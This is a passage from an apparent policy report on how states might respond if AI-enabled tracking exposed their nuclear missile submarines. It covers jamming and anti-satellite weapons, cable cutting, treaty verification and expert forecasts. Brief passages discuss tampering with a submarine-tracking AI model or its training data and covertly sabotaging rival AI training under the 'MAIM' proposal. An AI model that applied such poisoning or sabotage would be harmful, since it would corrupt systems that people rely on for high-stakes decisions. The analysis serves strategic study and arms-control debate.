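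A state could also place weapons on the seabed near an enemy's coast during peacetime. They would reach their targets much sooner than a Poseidon launched from the Barents Sea. At 70 knots, a weapon would take about ten and a half hours to reach New York from near Bermuda, and less from closer to the coast. But the state could not openly guard a weapon there. The enemy might find it with the survey vessels it uses to inspect cables, and the discovery could start the crisis the weapon was meant to deter.

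Pimpale lists "doomsday weapons", including some meant for mass contamination, among the ways a state might respond if it could no longer protect its ordinary nuclear forces. Such a weapon could kill people in neutral countries and in the state that used it, so an enemy might doubt that any government would order its use. Automating that order might make the threat more believable, but it would carry all the dangers of automatic retaliation.

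## Attacking the sensors, satellites and AI systems that find submarines

A state whose submarines had become trackable could attack the tracking system instead of changing its own nuclear forces. An ocean-wide system would need sensors on the seabed and in orbit, uncrewed vehicles, links to carry their data, and computers to turn the data into tracks. Several states already have weapons that could disrupt parts of such a system, although they bought them for other reasons. The most developed are counterspace weapons, which jam, blind, hack or destroy an opponent's satellites.

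| Target | Ways to disrupt it | How long the damage lasts | Could the victim identify the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Jamming, lasers, hacking, missiles | From minutes (jamming) to permanently (missiles) | Easily after a missile launch, with difficulty after hacking |
| Seabed arrays and their cables | Cutting cables, damaging sensors | Weeks or months, until a repair ship arrives | With difficulty, because anchors and fishing gear also break cables |
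| Uncrewed vehicles | Capture, ramming, jamming | Until a spare arrives | Easily if a ship takes one at the surface, rarely under water |
| Communication links | Radio or acoustic jamming | Until the jamming stops | Often, because a strong jammer gives away its position |
| Data centres | Hacking, cutting the power, bombing | From hours to years | Easily after bombing, with difficulty after hacking |
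| AI models and training data | Tampering | Until the owner notices and retrains the model | Rarely |

Attacks that do little lasting damage can still be hard to hide. A jammer does no permanent harm, but if it covers only the area around a submarine, it can show roughly where the submarine is. In December 2016, China took an American underwater drone from the surface of the South China Sea, in full view of the US Navy ship that had launched it. The drone had been measuring water temperature and salinity, which affect sonar's range. China returned it five days later, after Washington protested.

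Tampering with a model is the hardest attack to trace, but it could backfire. If the tampering made the model miss submarines, its owner would have less reason to attack. But if it produced high-confidence false positives, the owner might believe it had found the whole fleet and strike. A saboteur would therefore do better to make the owner distrust the system than to deceive the owner, and might even want the owner to discover the tampering.

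### Why a short disruption may be enough

To destroy a whole fleet, an attacker needs every step to work against every boat, so weakening one step helps the defender greatly. Suppose jamming cut the reliability of one of the five steps from 98% to 50%. The chance of destroying one boat would fall from 90% to 46%, and the chance of destroying all eight would fall from 43% to 0.2%. These figures assume the jamming succeeds or fails separately for each boat. If it hid either all eight or none, the attacker would still have about a 25% chance of destroying the whole fleet.

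The disruption would not need to last long. After ten hours without contact, even a slow submarine would have moved far enough that the searchers would have to find it again, and a missile aimed at its last known position would almost certainly miss.

Blinding sensors can also cost much less than building a new nuclear force. If an opponent relies on 100 small radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each, destroying them all with $20 million interceptor missiles that never miss would cost $2 billion. That is two to four times what the satellites cost to build, but less than a fifth of the cost of a new US missile submarine, which is more than $10 billion and takes about a decade to reach its first patrol.

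Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a study of Russian thinking about war in low Earth orbit, explains that the United States had few satellites during the Cold War and that each cost far more than the weapons that threatened it. From 1978 to 1993 the Soviet Union, and then Russia, kept in service a system that would launch a satellite to approach an American one and blow up beside it. That method is expensive against large numbers of cheap satellites. Against them, a state does better with jammers and lasers, which it can use repeatedly, or with a single explosion that damages many satellites at once.

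The savings may be temporary, because the opponent can launch more satellites and repair its cables. A state that disabled its opponent's sensors for a few months would still need quieter submarines or another kind of nuclear force by the time the opponent restored them.

### Seabed networks and broken cables

Disabling seabed sensors would protect a submarine fleet more than disabling satellites, because searchers still find submarines mainly by sound. The US Navy's Integrated Undersea Surveillance System, which grew out of SOSUS, combines arrays of underwater microphones on the seabed with ships that tow long strings of them.

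China is building a five-layer sensor network that reaches from the seabed to space, according to Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok, linking their communications and sharing tracks in real time. Following an exercise target close to a Russian naval base is much easier than following an American missile submarine across the Pacific. But shared data would complicate an attack on the Chinese network. If Russia could replace the data China had lost, the United States would have to attack a second nuclear power's sensors or accept that China could still track its submarines.

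A cable is a tempting target because an attack on it could pass for an accident. Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 faults in commercial cables each year. In 2021 Norway's Institute of Marine Research reported that more than four kilometres of cable had vanished from its seabed observatory off the country's northern coast. Scientists used the observatory's instruments to study marine life, but the instruments could also detect submarines. Nobody has publicly proved who took the cable.

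Suspects may escape punishment even when they are identified. In December 2024 Finnish authorities boarded the tanker *Eagle S*, which they suspected of dragging its anchor across a power cable and several telecommunications cables in the Gulf of Finland. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The cables were civilian, and the incident is not evidence that a state has attacked a submarine-tracking network.

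Deniability can also work against the defender, because in a crisis a navy that suddenly lost an array might blame its opponent when a trawler was responsible. Underwater encounters are just as easy to misread. The Center for Maritime Strategy warns that a malfunction or collision involving an uncrewed vehicle near a missile submarine could cause a false alarm and then escalation. Either side could mistake a vehicle that was only following the submarine for one about to attack it.

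### Anti-satellite programmes

Thirteen countries are developing ways to attack satellites, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. In war, states have used only non-destructive methods, such as jamming. The United States, Russia, China and India have also destroyed their own satellites in tests, producing 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris. Of these, 2,773 are still in orbit, where they can hit anyone's satellites.

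China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile in 2007 and later turned the design into an operational weapon, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. U.S. intelligence agencies think China also wants weapons that can reach satellites 36,000 kilometres up, where the United States keeps many of its missile-warning satellites. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks China is turning towards "soft-kill" weapons that disable satellites without smashing them, partly to reduce the risk of escalation.

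Lasers are one way to attack satellites. Altman (2026) reports in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) warned in October 2026 that China could have laser or similar weapons in orbit by the end of the decade. The agency believes China already has several lasers on the ground that can disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats while accelerating its own military*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Deng (2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who accuses Washington of exaggerating the threat to excuse its own weapons in space. Each government has an interest in promoting its own account. Neither has linked the Chinese programme to missile submarines, and the US Space Force thinks the programme is mainly meant to keep the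 United States out of a regional war.

Russia's programme is more closely tied to nuclear deterrence. Stein argues that Moscow has always invested in anti-satellite weapons partly to keep its ability to retaliate credible, and that its planners expect to attack American satellites at the start of a nuclear war. Recent articles in *Military Thought*, a journal linked to the Russian defence ministry, propose blinding satellite cameras with lasers and putting jamming satellites into the same orbits as Starlink, the American commercial internet network. The articles also suggest releasing clouds of material 5 to 8 kilometres above the ground, which would cheaply but temporarily block the signals between satellites and their users.

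Western intelligence agencies think Russia could soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite, though Russia denies preparing one. Experts cited in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead into* (2026) say that if such a weapon exploded in space, it would disable about a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days, and others might fail later. David (2026) reports in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* that the US Defense Intelligence Agency expects thousands of satellites to be lost or degraded.

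An explosion in orbit would be a poor way to hide submarines, because satellite radar cannot see through water and seabed microphones would keep working. It would hurt a search for mobile launchers more. If satellites passed over a road every 24 minutes on average, losing a third of them would lengthen the average gap to 36 minutes. Writers in *Military Thought* worry about small radar satellites because these can see through cloud and some kinds of camouflage. Stein thinks the main targets would be Starlink, commercial satellites that help Ukraine, and the orbiting interceptors that Washington plans for its Golden Dome missile defence. The explosion would damage Russian satellites too, but Western forces rely on satellites more.

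### Choosing when to attack

A state that attacked the tracking system in peacetime would give its opponent time to repair the damage, find out how the attack worked and prevent the next one. It would also start a confrontation over a threat that might never have led to war. In return, it would gain a few hours or months of better concealment when nobody was about to attack its submarines.

The same attack would be worth much more in a crisis, because the tracking state would have no time for repairs and ten hours without contact might save the submarine fleet. But a state preparing a first strike would also attack satellites and communications, so the tracking state would have to decide quickly what the attack was for. If it had been following every enemy submarine and expected to lose them all within hours, it might also think it had to strike immediately or give up the chance.

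States can further shorten the time for this decision by placing weapons near their targets in advance. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'The West can't stop me'* that in October 2026 Washington accused Russia of deliberately moving a military satellite close to an American-registered one linked to the war in Ukraine. A satellite that has spent weeks beside another could attack it with almost no warning, but it might be there only to take pictures. Several countries now want "bodyguard" satellites to protect their own, and these would need much the same ability to approach another satellite.

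A recent exercise described in Small Wars Journal (2026) found that the nature of space makes it difficult to identify an attacker or judge how far a conflict has escalated. Four American teams responded to events over an imaginary 180 days, from China capturing a satellite to a nuclear explosion in low orbit. The organisers never told one team who was responsible. Livingstone (2026) covers a war-gaming report which found that the United States has no tested response to a nuclear explosion in space.

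Russia may be especially likely to misread American actions in orbit. An Atlantic Council study, summarised in Payload's *How to Better Deter Russia in Orbit*, argues that Russian leaders' worries about their own weaknesses could lead them to see these actions as an attempt to disarm Russia. If Russia's submarines became trackable, those worries would grow, and Russia would have more reason to attack American satellites.

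### A satellite with two jobs

Some satellites support both conventional and nuclear operations. Some American communications satellites, for example, can carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military messages. Nobody has publicly identified a missile-warning satellite that also tracks submarines, but a future one could carry instruments for both, or relay data from underwater sensors while watching for launches.

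Suppose the United States has such a satellite and a rival disables it during a crisis. Before the loss, American officials think there is a 1% chance that the rival is about to launch a nuclear attack, a 20% chance that it only wants to hide its submarines, and a 79% chance that it plans neither. They think there is a 90% chance that the rival would disable the satellite before a nuclear attack, and a 50% chance that it would do so if it only wanted to hide its submarines. If the rival plans neither, the satellite has a 0.1% chance of failing by itself.

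The chance that a nuclear attack is coming, given the loss, is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.001) ≈ 8%

So the loss raises the officials' estimate from 1% to 8%. If the satellite had only watched for missiles, a rival trying to hide its submarines would have had no reason to attack it, and its loss would have raised the estimate to about 90%.

| | Satellite with both jobs | Warning satellite only |
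|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the satellite | 11% | 1% |
| Chance of a nuclear attack if it is lost | 8% | 90% |
| Chance of losing it with no nuclear attack planned | 10% | 0.1% |

Giving the satellite a second job makes an attack on it less alarming, because a rival might attack it without planning a nuclear strike. But it also makes the United States about a hundred times as likely to lose its warning satellite when nobody is planning a nuclear attack. Even 8% is high enough to frighten a president, who might respond by sending bombers into the air or raising the alert level, and the rival's sensors would detect either move.

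Losing satellite data would also make later warnings of a submarine attack harder to check. A warning might come too late, or from a single radar that no other sensor could confirm.

A temporary attack would not remove this danger. Blinding the satellite for six hours would do no permanent damage, but land-based missiles need only half an hour to arrive. Jamming only the link that carried submarine data would be safer, provided the warning data travelled separately. The United States could separate the two kinds of data by putting submarine tracking and missile warning on different satellites, but this would cost more, and the rival would know exactly which one to attack. The United States could also keep spare warning satellites, so that it would still have missile warning if it lost one.

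### Sabotaging the AI first

A state whose submarines were at risk might prefer to stop the tracking system from ever working. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, rival great powers would threaten to sabotage its projects rather than let it turn its lead into lasting dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear states. Finding every hidden submarine would be one way to achieve that dominance.

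Sabotage could begin with covert interference with a model's training and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or chip factories. If each side knew the other could do this, neither would have much to gain by racing ahead in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat less dangerous by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, letting rivals see into their data centres, and building data centres far from cities. Pimpale also lists attacks on AI, including disrupting the supply of chips and skilled researchers, among the ways to prevent a disarming strike.

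A saboteur would need to know what to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals would find this much harder than Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge, since counting chips and data centres may not reveal how far a project has advanced. The problem is worse for submarine tracking, because a model that recognises a submarine's sound could be small enough to run on a navy's own computers, and the navy could keep copies in several places. Bombing the country's largest data centre might slow its AI companies without affecting its ability to track submarines.

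The saboteur would also have to decide when to attack. Better batteries and general AI that speeds up research threaten submarines only indirectly. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that states lack clear limits whose violation they could detect. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to develop the ability to carry out a disarming strike. A rival that acted at the start of that period would be attacking a project that did not yet threaten anything, but if it waited until the end, the sensors might already be in place.

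MIRI also doubts that sabotage could prevent progress for long. If each successful operation set the rival back six months, a state would need 16 of them to gain eight years, the time Russia takes to build a missile submarine. The rival would improve its security after each one. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise doubts that the threat of sabotage would restrain a determined rival.

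Better security could make sabotage more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or covertly disrupt, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. A government that bombed a data centre to protect its submarines might start a war in which it would need them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and is able to disrupt them.

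Russia and the United States would not meet that second condition equally. Pimpale describes Russia as having no significant AI industry, so the United States could not deter Russian sabotage by threatening the same in return. It would have to threaten something else, perhaps Russia's power stations or military networks, and the dispute would spread beyond AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM by arguing that the race to superintelligence would give states reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopted the proposal. That is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger, and MIRI agrees that states may not sit idly by. But it is a weaker argument for using sabotage to protect submarines. For that purpose, a government would probably do better to interfere with a rival's naval programme, or to wait and jam its sensors, than to attack the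 rival's whole AI industry over a capability that might never arrive.

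## Negotiating limits on tracking and on arsenals

A government can jam sensors, dig silos or shorten its launch procedures on its own, but each step gives its rivals a reason to respond. Rival governments could instead agree not to threaten some of each other's nuclear forces. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller describes three pathways for such talks. Nuclear states could pledge not to target second-strike forces, exchange information that makes those forces more predictable, or limit the technologies and weapons that threaten them. She wants discussions to begin now, while the forces are still hidden, and hopes that a shared fear of losing them will give rivals common ground.

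### What each side would promise

Nobody could directly check a pledge not to target submarines or mobile launchers, because a target list is a computer file. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A rival would have to judge compliance by behaviour, such as whether attack submarines still followed its missile boats out of port. The state that could already track the other's boats would gain most by cheating, since the other might rely on the pledge and send out fewer escorts.

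The pledge could still help in a conventional war. If Chinese leaders knew that American commanders had orders to avoid Chinese missile submarines, they would be more likely to treat the sinking of one as a mistake. Gottemoeller sees the pledge mainly as a foundation for other measures.

Measures that make forces more predictable include exchanges of data, frank discussions of how each side could protect its forces, and secure links between leaders. Each government could check the information it received against its own intelligence. A dishonest government could understate its forces or use the other side's data to plan an attack. Even a daily count of submarines at sea would help an attacker, who otherwise cannot tell when it has found them all. Releasing the count a year late would remove most of that danger. A direct link between leaders reveals much less. A president could use it to explain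 that his navy had jammed a tracking satellite to hide submarines and was not preparing to attack, but a leader who was preparing to attack would give the same explanation.

States could limit sensors, attack submarines or nuclear warheads. Gottemoeller admits that the history of controlling technology "is not encouraging", but thinks some verifiable limits could make a pledge more believable. She also wants to keep limits on nuclear arsenals, so that no state can suddenly pull ahead.

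Warhead limits would also protect submarines, because an attacker that locates a submarine some time before its warheads arrive needs many of them to cover everywhere the boat could have gone. If submarines move at 5 knots and each warhead destroys any boat within two nautical miles, an attacker that located eight boats an hour before its warheads arrived would need at least 56 warheads to cover them all. If it located them three hours before, it would need more than 450. A state that secretly kept extra warheads could therefore use poorer tracking to attack.

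### Proposals from the Cold War

American and Soviet strategists discussed several such limits. *SSBN Survivability* (Hayes, 1982), a thesis by an American naval officer, examined five that had been in the open literature since the early 1970s. Hayes thought they might come up in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks then under way in Geneva. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had said that both sides could withdraw their missile submarines from their large patrol areas and restrict them to agreed limits.

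| Proposal | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctuaries for missile submarines | By finding intruders, which are themselves hard to detect | Boats have less room to hide |
| No tests of missile warheads that plunge into the sea and explode at depth | By watching missile tests | Ordinary warheads could still destroy boats at shorter range |
| No trailing of missile boats with active sonar | The crew would hear the pulses | Hunters could still trail by listening |
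| Fewer attack submarines | By counting them in port | Navies need them for other work |
| No large fixed active sonars | By listening for them | Defenders would lose them too |

The two bans on active sonar would be fairly easy to enforce, because the victim would hear a violation. But they would not restrict passive listening, where AI offers the clearest improvement. The ban on testing warheads against underwater targets remains more useful, because an attacker who had never run such tests would be less sure of destroying a submarine, however well software located it.

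None of the five became part of a strategic arms treaty. The 1991 treaty that came out of the Geneva talks limited missiles, bombers and warheads, but not submarine hunting.

One reason is that navies hunt missile submarines and attack submarines with the same equipment. Hayes set out to weigh any gain in missile boats' safety against the damage to other anti-submarine work. In a war in Europe, NATO would have needed its attack submarines and patrol aircraft to protect convoys crossing the Atlantic. A limit on these forces low enough to make Soviet missile boats safe might have left the convoys exposed to Soviet attack submarines. Seabed microphones can guard a cable and record whales as well as listen for a missile boat, so a ban would have to cover how their owner uses the recordings.

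Washington also wanted to keep the ability to threaten Soviet missile boats. Hayes argued that American doctrine had shifted from simply deterring an attack towards being able to fight a nuclear war. The navy's strategy in the 1980s then explicitly targeted the Soviet boats. Brezhnev was asking the Americans to give up an advantage they were trying to use. His newer submarines could already reach the United States from waters near home, so he would probably have given up less under the restriction.

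The third problem was that complying with an agreement could expose the submarines it was meant to protect. In Stefanick's example, the ten hunters searching 30 million square kilometres of ocean would have about a one in 50,000 chance of finding all eight American missile boats within 180 days. If the Americans kept a promise to stay within 3 million square kilometres and the hunters broke their promise to stay out, the chance would rise to about two in three.

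### Counting missiles and inspecting software

A ballistic missile is large, slow to build and useless without a launcher. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If one side hid illegal missiles at two of its 40 sites, inspectors visiting 18 sites at random would have about a 70% chance of reaching at least one of the two. Satellites would improve those odds.

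Software doesn't need a dedicated site. If a navy ran a banned tracking program in one of 5,000 computer rooms, inspectors making 18 random visits would have about a 0.4% chance of reaching that room. The navy could also copy the program elsewhere and delete the original before they arrived.

Inspectors who did find it would still have to work out what it could do. A program that identifies ships by their sound might be used to protect convoys, and the vessels it recognises depend on its training. Operators can retrain such a program within minutes, as in the American test near Hawaii, so they could teach it to recognise a new submarine soon after it passed inspection. To find out whether it already recognised a particular submarine, the inspectors would have to play it a recording of that submarine, which is the training data the rival wants.

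Gottemoeller accepts that the hardware limits in older treaties will not be enough when so much depends on software, but points out that the sensors and data analysis that expose nuclear forces can also be used to check an agreement. She is right about much of the hardware, since better satellites can count silos, mobile launchers and attack submarines in port, and can spot ships laying cable for a seabed network. Verification is also less demanding than an attack. One clear picture a week is enough to count the submarines in a harbour, while an attacker needs to know within minutes where a boat at sea is. Sensors may therefore be good enough to verify a treaty long before they make a first strike possible.

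Her reply works less well for limits on tracking. Satellite images cannot show what a program has learned, and to confirm that every missile submarine was inside its agreed area, a monitor would have to find them all.

Her suggestion that states extend an old arms-control rule to the new sensors raises a further difficulty. Under that rule, neither side interferes with the satellites and other equipment that the other uses to monitor a treaty. But a state can use the same satellite to count mobile launchers for a treaty and to look for them before an attack. Russia might have to give up using lasers against such satellites. States would also have to agree on when launchers may be hidden and when they must be visible for counting. That is feasible for truck-mounted launchers, which could park in the open on certain days, and submarines are already visible in port.

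Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements on AI in general. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so the technology will not make an agreement outdated as fast as people fear. It adds that commercial companies developed much of the technology, and that some of their standards and tests are already public. The first argument has some force for sonar, since a navy still has to install equipment and train crews even if it can update a model in minutes. The second argument has little force for sonar, because navies train their models on secret recordings and have good reason to keep the test results secret too.

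### An intruder in the sanctuary

Suppose the United States and China each set aside a sanctuary, China's in the South China Sea and America's off the coast of Washington State. Each promises to keep its submarines and underwater vehicles out of the other's sanctuary. A Chinese patrol then recovers an American underwater vehicle carrying a microphone from the Chinese sanctuary. The United States says the vehicle belongs to oceanographers and drifted in after a malfunction.

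Before the discovery, Chinese officials thought there was a 10% chance that the United States was cheating. If it was, they expected a 60% chance of catching one of its vehicles in any given year. If it was not, they expected a 10% chance of finding a stray. The chance of cheating, given the discovery, is

(0.10 × 0.6) ÷ (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 40%

The innocent explanation is still more likely. But a navy that thought there was a 40% chance of spies in its sanctuary would probably want to move its submarines, and if it moved them outside the zone, it would itself be breaking the agreement.

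More evidence could change the estimate sharply. If half of spying vehicles would be found near a missile submarine, but only 2% of strays would, finding this one near a submarine raises the chance of cheating to about 94%. To convince anyone else, China would have to reveal where its submarine had been and how well its sensors could detect an intruder. China might prefer to say nothing, which would leave the United States, if it had cheated, unsure whether China knew.

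The two governments could reduce the confusion by registering their vehicles and reporting any they lost. If that cut the chance of finding an unexplained stray from 10% a year to 1%, the chance of cheating would be 87% when an unreported vehicle was found. The finder could return a reported vehicle without the kind of protest that followed China's capture of an American drone in 2016. The rule would not bind Japan or other countries outside the agreement, whose vehicles might carry American equipment.

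A year without a discovery would be weak evidence of compliance, since on the same assumptions it would lower the estimated probability of cheating only from 10% to about 5%. Even that reduction depends on the Chinese navy being able to search its zone thoroughly. The United States would have more trouble policing a large zone in the open Pacific. Sanctuaries are easiest to check in bastions, where submarines are already best protected.

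### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement caps the American and Russian arsenals (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked on a replacement. President Donald Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations with Russia or China have followed.

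Moscow says it wants talks on a replacement. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said they should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Washington broke off an earlier dialogue on strategic stability after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

China has had even less practice at this. Its last formal meeting on nuclear arms control with the United States was in November 2023, and it declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Such visits would be a modest version of Gottemoeller's second pathway.

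On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They gave no timetable and announced no talks on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

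China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in arms reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump told Fox News that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, more than half its stockpile, in return for a halt to China's buildup. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China joins any talks. The omission may mean China is slightly more willing to negotiate, or it may only reflect the occasion.

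The day after the summit, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms-control talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He said the meeting might, however, bring a detailed look at the subject closer. Five days later Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said the three foreign ministries would continue work on the matters the leaders had discussed, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. The two statements are compatible, because officials may meet to discuss nuclear risks without negotiating any limits.

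Kimball notes that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would rule out many of the responses available to a state whose submarines became trackable, so that state would be the first to want to leave it. The five governments would find a freeze easier to agree on while they all still trust their submarines to stay hidden.

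The existing commitments on AI and nuclear weapons concern launch decisions. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a September proposal that builds on the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden in favour of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing. But Perry World House notes that governments have yet to formally commit to renouncing AI systems that would decide on their own to launch. Even a binding commitment of that kind would let a navy use AI to find every missile submarine, as long as a person ordered any attack.

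### Why the leader might bargain

Hayes reproduces a chart by the analyst Gay Hammerman showing how American strategists in the 1970s thought about vulnerable nuclear forces. If only one side's retaliatory forces are vulnerable, the other side has a political and military advantage and might be able to strike first. If both sides' forces are vulnerable, each is strongly tempted to launch a surprise attack. A country that leads in sensing may have the one-sided advantage for a while, then end up with both sides vulnerable when its rival catches up.

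The value of an agreement to the leader therefore depends heavily on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose that over 30 years the leader could track its rival alone for the first five, and each could track the other for the remaining 25. Under an agreement that kept both fleets hidden throughout, the leader would give up five years of advantage and avoid 25 years of danger. Signing would be worthwhile if a year of mutual tracking did at least a fifth as much harm as a year of sole tracking did good. If the lead would last 20 years, the harm would have to be at least twice as large as the benefit. Doubts about enforcement can raise these thresholds. If the leader gave up its early advantage for certain, but the agreement had only a 50% chance of preventing mutual tracking later, both thresholds would double.

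Gottemoeller thinks the American lead in watching the earth from space is "likely to be ephemeral", because China is close behind and Russia has the expertise to compete. She therefore thinks Washington should offer to limit tracking while it still has something to trade. But she also urges the United States not to let anyone overtake it in advanced technology. These recommendations are in tension, because a rival that sees Washington pushing ahead with the technology may doubt that it intends to stop.

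The country ahead in tracking could also bargain because its advantage was making it less safe. If Russia responded to American tracking by putting more missiles on high alert, the United States would face a greater risk of a mistaken launch without being sure it could destroy every submarine. It could then offer to keep its tracking forces out of the Russian bastions in return for lower alert levels or fewer warheads. Satellite images could show how many silos and launchers Russia had, but not whether it still planned to launch on warning.

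The Cold War gives little reason to expect states to agree to limits on tracking, because the United States kept tracking Soviet submarines while it was ahead. But it could expect its lead to last because that lead was based on quiet submarines. A lead based on software might not last, because a rival could steal the model or train its own.

Secrecy makes an early bargain even less likely. A navy that had secretly learned to track its rival's submarines would have to hint at its method, or at least its success, to win concessions for giving up the ability. The rival could then look for a countermeasure instead of making concessions, and if it found one, the first navy would lose its bargaining leverage.

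## Which responses experts expect and which they fear most

The Soviet Union is the only clear example of a state that changed its forces because an enemy was tracking its missile submarines. Forecasts of how other states would respond therefore rest mostly on expert workshops, hypothetical scenarios and deterrence theory. Much of this work is about related problems, such as mobile launchers becoming easier to find.

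### Responses that keep recurring

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three RAND Corporation workshops, held in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed how AI might strengthen or weaken deterrence by 2040. At the second workshop, which had 19 participants, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on software that learns to produce convincing fakes, thought instead that states would be able to fool the trackers.

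At the third workshop, 15 people, including Pentagon and State Department officials, considered how they would defeat such tracking. They suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They also discussed whether the United States should change its plans for new nuclear forces. They saw many weaknesses in the plans but no obviously better alternative.

Geist and Lohn sort the workshop participants' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought that tracking nuclear forces would be too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that believing the tracking worked would be enough to pressure a state to strike first or build more weapons. "Subversionists" thought that a state confident of fooling the software might do neither. The AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have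 under-represented the Complacents.

In RAND's worked example, an attacker targeting a mobile launcher with missiles that arrived ten minutes after the last sighting would need three large warheads or five smaller ones to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest agreements to keep such weapons at a distance. The nearest equivalent at sea is an attack submarine following a missile submarine, and that is much harder for a treaty partner to see.

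Other experts list similar responses. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, expects fear of a disarming strike to cause arms races, higher alert levels and mutual distrust. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a 2026 collection of expert essays, adds launch on warning, predelegation of launch authority and more emphasis on striking first. The collection's contributors are pessimistic about the short to medium term.

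This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts draw on much of the same literature (Gottemoeller cites Press, for example). A list of possible responses also doesn't show how likely each one is.

In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (2021), Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed English-language work by American and European universities and think tanks. He sorted its claims into 14 kinds of effect on peace, crises and war, and found that nearly every hypothesis had a counter-hypothesis. Some experts expected new technology to make states doubt their ability to retaliate and take greater risks to restore it. Others expected the technology to change little between large nuclear powers.

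Roberts did not count how many experts held each opinion or test which was right. He found that many writers assumed from the start that new technology was dangerous, and that few said how long it would take to mature. Most had never had to make such decisions in government. He concluded that the effect on nuclear use in a crisis would probably be marginal, since nothing foreseeable seemed likely to eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate.

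Neither the workshops nor the review had players lead a state that had just learned its submarines were trackable. Roberts proposed war games to test the competing hypotheses. In a useful game, some teams would learn that the tracking was real, others would learn only that it might be, and the organizers would compare their responses.

Russia offers some evidence of how a government responds when it loses confidence in a hidden force. Around 2000 it planned to scrap its heavy silo missiles and rely on mobile launchers, but it later invested in a new heavy silo missile, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn think Russian leaders had come to fear that the mobile launchers were vulnerable and wanted to be able to fire during an attack. If this is right, a possible threat to one hidden force led Russia to rely more on launching quickly, although it also kept its mobile launchers.

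### Why retaliation would probably survive

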